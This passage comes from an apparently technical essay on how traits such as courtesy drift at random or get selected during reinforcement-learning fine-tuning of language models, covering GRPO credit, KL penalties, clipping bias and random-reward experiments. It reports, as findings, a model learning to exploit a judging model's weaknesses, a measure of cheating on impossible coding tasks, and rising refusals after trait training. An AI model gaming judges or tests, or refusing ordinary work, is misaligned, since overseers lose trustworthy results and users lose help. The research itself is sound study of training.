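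Suppose instead that each of the four combinations has its own logit. Measuring time t in steps multiplied by η, the expected pushes are:

| Combination | Probability | Expected push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and courteous | sq | +s(1−s)q |
| Correct and curt | s(1−q) | +s(1−s)(1−q) |
| Wrong and courteous | (1−s)q | −s(1−s)q |
| Wrong and curt | (1−s)(1−q) | −s(1−s)(1−q) |

Under a softmax, a combination's probability changes by that probability times the gap between its own push and the average push. Weighted by probability, the average push is $s(1-s)(2s-1)[q^2+(1-q)^2]$. Adding up the changes for the two courteous combinations gives

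$$\frac{dq}{dt} = s(1-s)(2s-1)\left[q^2 - q\left(q^2+(1-q)^2\right)\right] = s(1-s)(2s-1)\,q(1-q)(2q-1)$$

The sign depends on 2s − 1 and 2q − 1. If the model succeeds more than half the time, the more common form of the trait grows. If it succeeds less than half the time, the trait moves towards an even split, because most of the training signal then comes from punishing failures, and failures with the more common form get more of the punishment.

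Suppose 60% of responses are courteous and η is 0.1. The courteous share then rises by an average of 0.046 percentage points per step when the success rate is 80%, and falls by the same amount when it is 20%. Under separate control, the expected change is zero at both success rates.

The formula is exact only at the start, because the update itself makes courtesy and correctness dependent. Correct answers become more courteous and wrong answers more evenly mixed. If L is the log-odds of courtesy among correct answers, the equations give dL/du = tanh(L/2), where u is the same clock as in Lattimore's analysis and the drift has the same form. The solution is

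$$\sinh(L/2) = e^{u/2}\,\sinh(L_0/2)$$

For wrong answers, the exponent is −u/2. The next table shows the expected course of training, starting from a success rate of 20% and with 60% of responses courteous.

| Success rate | Courteous, separate control | Courteous, joint control | Correct answers only, joint control | Wrong answers only, joint control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
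| 30% | 60% | 59% | 63% | 58% |
| 50% | 60% | 62% | 68% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 74% | 80% | 53% |
| 95% | 60% | 88% | 90% | 52% |
| 99% | 60% | 96% | 96% | 51% |

The pull towards an even split lowers courtesy by less than one percentage point and reverses when the success rate reaches about 30%. After that, the majority form takes over. The whole process takes about 900 steps with η = 0.1 and advantages that are not divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by it, as GRPO does, changes the speed but not the rows of the table.

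By the second row, courteous responses succeed slightly more often than curt ones, so courtesy is no longer strictly reward-orthogonal. The courteous line still has no effect on the tests, but joint control has created a correlation between courtesy and success, which allows hitchhiking.

Courtesy also rises less when the model starts with a higher success rate, because there is less left to learn. If the model succeeds 80% of the time when training begins, courtesy rises only from 60% to 83% by the time success reaches 99%.

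Joint control protects a disposition that most responses already show. If courtesy starts at 90% and success at 20%, courtesy dips to about 89% and ends above 99%. A trait that starts at 10% instead rises to about 11% and ends below 1%. This process therefore threatens uncommon dispositions, or those shown in only a slight majority of responses, much more than common ones.

Chance has the most influence near an even split. Suppose half of the responses are initially courteous, success rises from 20% to 99%, and every prompt shares the same four logits. With 512 rollouts per step, η = 0.1 and undivided advantages, chance would typically move courtesy about 5 percentage points away from 50% under this joint control, compared with about half a point under separate control. Even the larger shift is far from collapse. With a single group of eight per step and η = 1, however, one form would typically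 end up with about 90% of the responses.

### Where language models lie

A network with billions of shared parameters falls between the two extremes. Reinforcing a courteous correct answer probably makes courtesy somewhat more likely in other responses, including wrong ones, as it would if courtesy and correctness were controlled separately. It probably also strengthens the combination more than it strengthens either trait alone.

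Even a little joint control has some effect, but the effect shrinks quickly as joint control decreases. Suppose 50.5% of responses are courteous at first, and success rises from 20% to 99%. Under full joint control, the courteous share grows to about 60%. If only a tenth of the step size acts on individual combinations of courtesy and correctness, and the rest acts on separate controls for each, the share reaches only about 51%.

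The clearest test in a language model comes from another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, who had used Alice and Bob to show that reward can select a whole character. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to imitate three characters with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026, which supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. Each character answers questions labelled with years up to its cutoff and refuses later ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answering questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 characters both answer these questions, so neither should have had an advantage over the other.

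After this training, the model responded as the 2025 character 81% of the time. Even if all the other responses came from the 2026 character, the ratio between the two had risen from 3:1 in the fine-tuning data to more than 4:1. This fits the prediction that the more common of two equally rewarded alternatives gains on the other, but only weakly confirms it, because the model saw three times as many examples of the 2025 character and may have answered more accurately in that role. The fine-tuning also deliberately tied each character to its behaviour, and ordinary pretraining may not tie courtesy and code together in the same way.

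For ordinary reasoning models, most of the evidence concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Dang and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Pass@1 kept improving during reinforcement learning, but pass@k for larger k sometimes fell. They also measured diversity directly and found that solutions to a problem converged on one line of reasoning, but those measurements come from the supervised stage, so they don't show the effect of reinforcement learning.

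Pass@k is also an indirect measure of this kind of collapse. If a model can solve a problem by three methods and comes to use only one, its pass@k on that problem doesn't fall. Its pass@k falls only on problems where the method it kept fails and one of the two it dropped would have worked.

Lochab and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their method, UCPO, adds a penalty for departing from an equal spread over the correct answers. In practice, it keeps the total credit for correct rollouts the same but shifts part of it towards the less probable ones. With n correct rollouts in a group, rollout i receives the share

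$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

where $\hat q_i$ is its probability relative to the other correct rollouts, and τ was 0.2 in training. Plain GRPO gives each rollout 1/n.

| Model | Average pass@1, GRPO | Average pass@1, UCPO | Average pass@64, GRPO | Average pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
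| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

All three models improved at 64 samples, but single-sample accuracy fell by two points in the smallest. The largest gain, from 43% to 57% for Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 competition, amounts to four of the 30 problems. Correct solutions also became more varied. The average share of mathematical expressions that appeared in only one correct solution to a problem rose from 0.182 to 0.215.

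These results suggest that the way GRPO divides credit among correct answers affects diversity in real models. They don't show how much diversity GRPO had removed, because the comparison doesn't include the models before training. It is also unclear what the reweighting acts on, because the theory treats all solutions that use the same method as one answer, while the formula uses the probability of each complete text. Two long solutions can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so the reweighted fifth of the credit may go almost entirely to the least probable solution in each group, which will often be the longest.

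Aiming for an equal spread wouldn't preserve a model's dispositions either. If the penalty treated courteous and curt versions of a solution as different answers, it would push the share of courteous answers towards 50%, even in a model that had been courteous 99% of the time.

The gradient measurements by Huang, Xu and Li, described in the previous section, are more direct evidence. Credit spread mainly between solutions that used the same method, so mathematical methods seem to behave partly like answers with their own logits. A closing line may behave differently because the model can attach it to almost any solution. No one has made the same measurement for courtesy.

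Researchers could also test for joint control by measuring how often responses to the same prompts are courteous or curt before and after training, separately for correct and wrong answers. If the more common tone gains share among correct answers while wrong answers become more evenly mixed, the network is treating each combination of correctness and tone as a separate answer. If the log-odds of a courteous response shift by the same amount in both groups, the network probably controls courtesy separately from correctness.

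## What limits random drift

The reward never returns a reward-orthogonal trait to its starting point, so any limit on its drift has to come from elsewhere in the training recipe. The best-known candidate is the KL penalty, which penalizes departures from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference. When β is zero, the objective no longer depends on the reference model.

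### The pull of a KL penalty

If courtesy has a frequency of p now and p₀ in the reference model, the divergence for this one trait is

$$\mathrm{KL} = p\,\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

Its derivative with respect to p is z − z₀, the distance between the current logit and the reference logit. Since p changes by p(1−p) per unit of logit, each update adds a pull of

$$\Delta z_{\mathrm{KL}} = -\eta\beta\,p(1-p)\,(z-z_0)$$

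Write a for ηβp(1−p). Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − a and then adds a chance push with variance η²p(1−p)/N. The variance V of the displacement stops growing when the two effects balance:

$$V = (1-a)^2\,V + \frac{\eta^2 p(1-p)}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad V \approx \frac{\eta}{2\beta N}$$

The factor p(1−p) cancels because it affects both the strength of the pull and the size of the chance pushes. With η = 0.1, β = 0.01 and 512 rollouts per batch, the spread levels off at about 0.1 logits, or 2.5 percentage points for a trait at 50%.

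Reaching that level takes a long time. At p = 50%, the pull removes 63% of a displacement in 1/a steps, or 4,000 for these settings. The next table uses η = 0.1 and 512 rollouts throughout.

| β | Steps to remove 63% of a displacement | Spread after 1,000 steps | Spread after 10,000 steps | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0.070 | 0.22 | None |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.069 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
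| 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.062 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β for training with verifiable rewards and describes 1 as far above the usual range. At β = 0.01, the penalty would have very little effect over a run of 1,000 steps.

For a trait at 99%, the penalty's direct pull is weaker still and needs about 100,000 steps. But such a trait hardly moves from its own chance credit, so the penalty limits its drift mainly by restraining other traits that share its parameters. In the earlier example, where changes in 25 unrelated traits shifted courtesy too, a β of 0.01 would cut the spread of courtesy after 10,000 steps from 0.22 logits to about 0.1.

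Rad and colleagues find the same resting point in their model of GRPO. When the grader's verdicts carry no information, any positive β returns the share of wrong answers to its value in the reference model. Their equation uses a natural-gradient form of the penalty, which lacks the factor p(1−p) in the logit, so a trait with a frequency near 0% or 100% returns as fast as one at 50%. The equation also leaves out sampling noise. Their training runs used β = 0, so they didn't test the prediction.

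The penalty also counteracts the collapse among equally rewarded answers. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers end up in the same proportions as in the initial policy. At convergence, each answer's reward minus β times the log of the factor by which its probability has grown must be the same for all answers. Good answers have equal rewards, so their probabilities must have grown by the same factor. The penalty therefore preserves the initial diversity among good answers but can't add to it.

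With a constant step size, sampling noise keeps the policy fluctuating around this point. The return to it can also be slow. Once nearly every response is correct, the log-ratio of two good answers shrinks at a rate of 2ηβp(1−p) per step. This gives a time scale of about 2,000 steps near an even split and 50,000 if one answer has fallen to 1%. A run could therefore collapse early and end long before the penalty reversed the collapse.

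### The penalty as implemented

Trainers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, and the estimate can change the pull. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the common estimators. The one that the DeepSeekMath project used with GRPO is

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

The estimator's average equals the true divergence, but differentiating each sampled value doesn't give the true gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines this kind of bias in language-model training. For a single trait, the average pull is −ηβ(p − p₀), which matches the formula above only for small displacements. Suppose courtesy starts at 99%. If it falls to 50%, this pull is less than half the true gradient's pull. If it falls to 1%, the pull is more than ten times too strong, and it is erratic because most of it comes from the rare courteous responses. *DeepSeek-V3.2*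 (2025) corrects the bias by weighting each term by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time.

The strength of the penalty also depends on the scale of the advantages. Without GRPO's division, chance pushes are about half as large when half of responses pass, so the same β limits the spread to about half the level in the table. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* measures how many successful groups a run needs to learn a behaviour. The number was about the same with both β = 1 and GRPO's division as with neither, perhaps because the division enlarges the reward signal relative to the penalty.

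### What the penalty lets through

A penalty strong enough to limit random drift may still let selection change a trait a lot. In the earlier example, courteous responses pass one percentage point more often than the others, at an overall pass rate of 50%. Reward therefore raises the logit of courtesy by 0.02ηp(1−p) per step, and the penalty stops the rise at 0.02/β above the starting value. For β = 0.01, that is 2 logits, enough to take courtesy from 50% to 88%. At the same β, the limit on random drift is only 0.1 logits.

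*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the penalty against a much stronger source of selection. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to exploit weaknesses in the language model judging its answers. Raising β from 0 to several values up to 0.1 made little difference to this behaviour, as measured by a better judge.

The penalty also acts only on the responses that the model writes in training. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) tracked the probability that the model assigns to the prompts as well. This probability kept drifting from its initial value throughout training, while the KL divergence on responses stayed nearly flat. Similarly, a flat KL curve on programming tasks is weak evidence that a model still treats a bereaved user gently.

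### Whether developers use it

Recent recipes differ in their use of the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026) sets β to 0.0, and the study of judges left the penalty out by default. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, describe DAPO and similar methods as relying on clipping alone. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

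*Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, is a counterexample. Training failed catastrophically without the penalty and stayed stable with it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps the penalty, for stability and to keep the model's outputs varied. It notes that others have argued for dropping the penalty because models naturally move away from the reference when they learn long chains of thought.

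But *Scaling Up RL* also found that the penalty came to dominate the loss as training went on, making updates smaller and smaller. To fix this, it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates its reference as well and calls this standard practice. A nonzero β in a list of settings therefore doesn't necessarily tie a model to its starting point, though these recipes don't show what share of developers keep a fixed reference.

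*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives how resets affect rewarded behaviour. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the reset, m rounds give the same result as one round with a penalty coefficient of β/m, so ten rounds weaken the penalty tenfold.

For a reward-orthogonal trait, each reset makes the trait's drifted value the new target. Another random walk starts from there, and the variances of the rounds add up. With β = 0.04 and a reset every 1,000 steps, the spread after 10,000 steps would be 0.15 logits, three times as wide as with a fixed reference and about two-thirds as wide as with no penalty. A reference that follows the model continuously has a similar weakness. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exponential moving average as its reference. If such an average covered about the last 1,000 steps, a β of 0.01 would make the long-run spread only a fifth narrower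 than with no penalty.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes an extreme case in which the penalty's reference is the model that generated the current batch. Its GRPO baseline collapsed without this penalty when rewards were sparse. The penalty restrains repeated updates on one batch, but it doesn't keep the model close to the original over many batches.

### More rollouts and smaller steps

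Halving the learning rate halves the random spread, but it also halves the progress on useful behaviour. The fair comparison holds ηn constant, so that selection gets equally far. The spread can then be written as

$$\text{spread} = \frac{\eta n\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

where nN is the total number of rollouts. Halving the spread takes four times as many rollouts, however the trainer divides them into batches.

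This form of protection requires many rollouts. The standard example uses 5.12 million and ends with a spread of 0.22 logits. Reducing the spread to 0.05 logits would take about 100 million. A fixed reference with β = 0.04 achieves 0.05 logits with the original 5.12 million, but it requires running the reference model on every response and also restrains useful changes.

Stopping training once the reward has levelled off limits random drift. Further training brings little selection, but chance continues to push reward-irrelevant traits up or down in every group that still has mixed rewards. Without a penalty, another 5,000 steps would widen a spread of 0.22 logits to 0.27.

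Small steps keep each update close to the previous model, which Zhu and colleagues call a "one-step KL leash". Clipping has a similar purpose. Neither limits how far the model can drift over thousands of steps, because each step's distance is measured from the model just before it.

### Credit for the right part of the response

Subtracting a baseline removes some chance credit. With raw rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of an irrelevant trait's push is proportional to the pass rate q. Subtracting the prompt's average reward makes it proportional to q(1−q). This cuts the standard deviation to about a third of its original value when the model passes a prompt 90% of the time, but by only 5% when the pass rate is 10%. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) found that baselines made training more stable with small batches. GRPO and RLOO already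 subtract a baseline, but they still give the same credit to every part of a response.

Only credit that differs between parts can separate the courteous line from the code. Suppose a perfect critic knows the probability of passing at every point in the response, and the trainer credits each part with the change in that probability. For a response that ends up passing, on a prompt with a pass rate of 50%, the credit would be:

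| Part of the response | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after | Credit from the critic | Credit from a whole-response advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 50% | 50% | 0 | +0.5 |
| Code | 50% | 100% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Courteous closing line | 100% | 100% | 0 | +0.5 |

The greeting and the closing line get no credit in any batch, so direct credit no longer makes them drift at random. Many methods instead use the critic by comparing the final reward with its estimate at each token. These methods also give the closing line no credit, because the critic's estimate already reflects the outcome by then, but they still give the greeting +0.5, because it comes before the outcome is settled.

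A real critic learns from the same limited rollouts. If courteous responses happened to pass more often in the last few hundred batches, the critic may overestimate the value of a greeting and credit it in later batches for as long as the error lasts. Graders that label each step, like the one in SCOPE-RL, can also replace drift with selection.

A simpler option is to leave some tokens out of the update. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* similarly applies its length penalty to reasoning but not to formatting or the presentation of the final answer. A trainer that scores responses only by running their code could give zero advantage to everything outside the code block. The greeting and the closing line would then receive no direct credit, although changes in shared parameters could still affect them. This doesn't work for a trait such as patience, which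 may show in the reasoning, the comments and the choice of solution at once.

### Averaging independent runs

A developer can reduce random drift by training K copies of a model with different random seeds and averaging their weights. Chance pushes courtesy up in some copies and down in others, while selection moves it the same way in all of them. If the copies stay close enough to their common starting point that averaging their weights roughly averages their logits, the random spread shrinks by a factor of √K and the effect of selection remains. Four runs would reduce a spread of 0.22 logits to 0.11.

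Four runs also use four times as many rollouts, and under plain gradient steps a single run with a batch four times as large would do equally well. But separate runs make drift visible, because the variation in courtesy between the copies is a direct estimate of the random spread. If all the copies train on the same prompts, averaging won't remove the effect of any chance imbalance in those prompts.

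The evidence that averaging checkpoints limits random drift is indirect. Dang and colleagues averaged a late checkpoint with an early one from the same supervised fine-tuning run. The averaged model largely recovered the diversity (measured by pass@k) that fine-tuning had removed, and it also had a higher pass@1. But averaging with an earlier checkpoint moves every trait part of the way back to its earlier state, whether selection or chance had changed it.

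Zhu and colleagues compared five separately trained versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. For most of the weight matrices they examined in one layer, the overlap between the sets of weights that any two runs had changed was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The runs used different data and algorithms, so the starting model seems to partly determine which weights change. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so it can't show whether averaging the runs would cancel the changes or keep them.

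### Rewarding the trait itself

A developer who knows which disposition to protect can reward it, and even a weak reward is enough. Suppose 5% of training prompts reward courtesy, with a correlation of 0.2 between courtesy and advantage on those prompts and none on the rest. The correlation across the batch is then 0.01. If the same logit controls courtesy on all prompts, the cumulative effect of the reward exceeds typical random drift after about 20 steps of 512 rollouts.

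Rewarding a trait with a small bonus on every prompt can have a large effect under GRPO. In a group where every response passes the tests, the bonus is the only difference in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to a full-sized advantage. If 59% of groups would otherwise have identical rewards, as in the run that EP-GRPO recorded, those groups alone give an expected covariance of about 0.27 for a trait found in 50% of responses, compared with a typical chance covariance of 0.022. A bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect as a bonus of 0.1, and both could pull training away from improving the code. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small bonus has only a small effect.

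In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried the approach with broader dispositions. They generated conversations to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, in twelve domains such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They trained one model on a mixture of these conversations (5%) and standard reinforcement-learning data (95%), and a baseline on standard data alone with the same amount of compute.

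On held-out conversations covering seven of the traits, the model's average score was 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The model also did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations of honesty, safety, health advice and related behaviour, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three evaluations were significantly worse.

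In the most informative comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations the same and changed the reward. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly over the baseline with the trait rewards, but none did when the reward was for general helpfulness and instruction-following on the same 5% of data. At least in this experiment, practising on situations that call for honesty was not enough to produce the improvement.

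Another model was trained with trait rewards only in health conversations. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This suggests that the network's control of such traits is partly shared across domains, as the 20-step estimate assumes.

The trait-trained model was also more resistant to a harmful instruction. When told to act as a bad medical adviser, its average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A test with harmful fine-tuning is harder to interpret because its comparison model had received no reinforcement learning.

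The training made the model more cautious. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations. Refusals don't account for most of the gains, since the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both it and the baseline had answered. The model matched or beat the baseline on tests of science, mathematics, programming and instruction-following.

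The experiment wasn't designed to measure random drift. Its error bars cover variation between sampled responses, not how much identical training runs would differ by chance. Three different mixtures of trait data produced similar gains, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall result, but some of the smaller differences on single evaluations could still be drift.

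## What random-reward experiments show

A trainer can remove selection entirely by rewarding each response only if a fair coin lands heads. In this *random-reward training*, every trait is reward-orthogonal, including correctness, so any change in the model must come from chance or from a bias in the training algorithm. Researchers can tell the two apart by repeating the run with different random seeds, because random drift mainly makes the runs differ from each other, while a bias in the algorithm shifts their average.

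### What coin flips should do

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that coin-flip rewards give an expected push of zero. Suppose the four responses in a group get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0. The rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1 were equally likely and would have reversed every advantage, so the two updates cancel on average. A group of G responses has mixed rewards with probability $1-2^{1-G}$, which is 87.5% for groups of four and 99.2% for groups of eight. This probability replaces m, the share of mixed groups, in the variance formula derived earlier.

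The proof applies to the raw gradient. Clipping and the Adam optimiser transform that gradient and may not keep its average at zero. Noise can also change an average through curvature alone, as it does for a courteous line at 99%, so a small average change doesn't prove that the algorithm is biased.

### Large gains on a mathematics test

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported gains much larger than expected from random drift. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, for 300 steps and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Accuracy started at 49.4% and rose by 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded and by 21.4 points when coin flips decided the rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, copied every setting except the prompt. They list a batch size of 128, groups of 16 rollouts and no KL penalty.

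Chance credit to correct answers is far too weak to explain a change of 21 points. With correct rewards, the logit of accuracy rose by about 1.3 in 300 steps. If the covariance between correctness and advantage averaged 0.2, the value assumed earlier for Python problems, η was about 0.02 for correctness. Coin-flip rewards on 2,048 rollouts per step would then typically change accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points over 300 steps. Either something pushed the model consistently in one direction, or chance changed another trait that strongly affects accuracy, such as the layout of the answer.

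According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition. In the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, described earlier, training with a grader whose verdicts carried no information raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by only 0.6 points across five runs with groups of eight.

Chen and colleagues describe work by Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and could harm it. This result is hard to compare with that of Shao and colleagues because Oertell and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size, and trained on different problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

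### Recalled answers and better prompts

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputes what the Qwen gains mean. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. Many of the test problems were therefore probably in Qwen's training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced lasting gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, hypothesizing that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

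Contamination could explain what the model became better at, but not why coin-flip rewards would favour recall, since a recalled answer is no more likely to be rewarded than any other.

Prompting may also account for part of the gain. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a "spurious prompt" improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with coin-flip rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone claims reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

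Two sets of results suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues found large gains in some random-reward runs on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. The model's earlier training had included similar problems, but it is very unlikely to have memorised the answers to these. Chen and colleagues found gains in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their Llama evidence is hard to interpret because they describe the Llama family as uncontaminated in one place but say elsewhere that this model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

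### How clipping can give noise a direction

GRPO's clipping works on one token at a time. Let r be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. If the response has a positive advantage, the trainer stops raising the token's probability once r exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the trainer stops lowering it once r falls below 0.8. At the first update on a batch, r is 1, so clipping has no effect. It can take effect only when the trainer makes further updates on the same batch or when small numerical differences move r away from 1.

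A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60% or fall to 40% before clipping takes effect. A token at 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never stops it from rising. The limits are easier to compare as changes in log-odds.

| Original probability | Largest rise before clipping | Largest fall before clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
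| 80% | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| 90% | No limit | 1.25 |

Suppose several updates on one batch would together raise or lower a token's log-odds by 2, depending on the coin. Without clipping, the average change is zero. If clipping stops each movement at its limit, the log-odds of a token with 90% probability rise by 2 half the time and fall by 1.25 the other half, for an average gain of 0.38. A token with 1% probability loses 0.02 on average. Clipping therefore turns random rewards into an average push towards tokens the model already tends to write. If the updates are too small to reach the limits, the push disappears.

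*Spurious Rewards* attributes Qwen's gains to a clipping bias of this sort, which amplifies behaviour that was already common after pretraining. Gupta and Joshi note that in Qwen2.5-Math this behaviour is reasoning in the style of computer code. If Qwen's code-style answers are correct more often than its other answers, accuracy rises as they become more common, even though the reward favours neither. The same bias would make a courteous habit more common if most responses already showed it, and less common if it were rare.

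### The dispute over clipping

Chen and colleagues argue that the bias is too small to matter. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They calculate that the correction from clipping is at most about one-seventeenth as large as the unclipped term.

This ratio compares typical sizes and ignores direction, so it doesn't settle the question. If the correction always pointed the same way and were one-seventeenth the size of the random term, its total would exceed the accumulated noise after about 290 responses, which is fewer than a single batch contains.

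The experiments by Mao and colleagues are more convincing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes lost accuracy with it. They also tried stricter clipping thresholds of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the rest reached about 70% accuracy regardless of the threshold. They point out that Shao and colleagues also had occasional successes without clipping. So clipping isn't necessary for the gains, though it may make them more or less likely.

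Clipping did consistently affect entropy, which fell in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. The fall fits the table above. The rise resembles the curvature effect described earlier, in which noise pulls lopsided choices towards an even split. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues calculate that unclipped noise raises the expected entropy when the more likely option has a probability above 82.4%, and lowers it otherwise. Their calculation uses the natural policy gradient, which exaggerates changes to probabilities near 0% and 100%, but the measured entropy moved in the predicted direction.

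As an alternative explanation for the gains, Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because they write few wrong answers for the coin to reward. If $n_c$ of the G responses in a group are correct, random rewards deprive those responses of an average total advantage of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

But this is the total advantage that correct rewards would have given them. On average, coin-flip rewards provide no useful signal, however strong the model is. The formula can help explain why accuracy fluctuates less in models that are nearly always right, but it doesn't explain why those models would improve.

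### Small averages and wide spreads

Mao and colleagues provide the best evidence on the spread between seeds because they report every run's final score. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for 500 updates on arithmetic word problems. Each update used one group of four responses, so a run had only 2,000 rollouts. They trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the network, and left the original weights unchanged.

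Eight runs with random rewards started from each of 12 checkpoints from mid-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers use more carefully chosen data. Average accuracy across all 96 runs rose from 18.5% to 22.2%, but individual runs ended anywhere from 0% to 89.5%. Accuracy reached 50% at some scheduled test in 35 runs, but only 15 runs were still at or above 50% at the end. Such temporary gains would be expected from a random walk. Correct rewards brought nearly every run from these checkpoints above 90%.

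The averages for single checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Each average covers only eight runs, so one or two lucky runs can determine it. A researcher who tried only a few seeds, or reported only the best one, could easily mistake variation between runs for improvement.

To find out how much the results depend on the model being trained, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same responses with the same coin-flip rewards. One checkpoint was from the end of pretraining and the other from just after the start of mid-training. They ran each combination 16 times, without clipping or a KL penalty.

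| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean change (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Range of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5–9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 21.2 | 1.5–80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 4.0 | 0–14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 16.3 | 10.5–57.0% |

The second row looks like random drift. Six of the later checkpoint's runs improved, nine got worse and one stayed the same, and the mean gain of 4.5 points depends heavily on the run that reached 80%. The fourth row doesn't look like drift, because 13 runs improved and only two got worse. These runs had no clipping, so the upward trend must have another cause, perhaps the optimiser or the way the scorer reads answers.

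Only one of the six statistical tests that Mao and colleagues planned remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It compared how far accuracy moved, in either direction, when both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's responses. The later checkpoint's accuracy changed by an average of 13.56 points, and the earlier one's by 1.75. No test of average gain remained significant, so the evidence that accuracy improved is weaker.

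Even this result partly reflects the starting scores, because a given change in logit moves accuracy nearly five times as many percentage points at 13.5% as at 2.5%. The scorer also affects the result, because the model sometimes invents another question after answering the first, and the scorer may take a number from the invented one. When Mao and colleagues cut off the text before the invented question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and fell to an average of 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the responses it trained on, a large drop that the main scorer had obscured.

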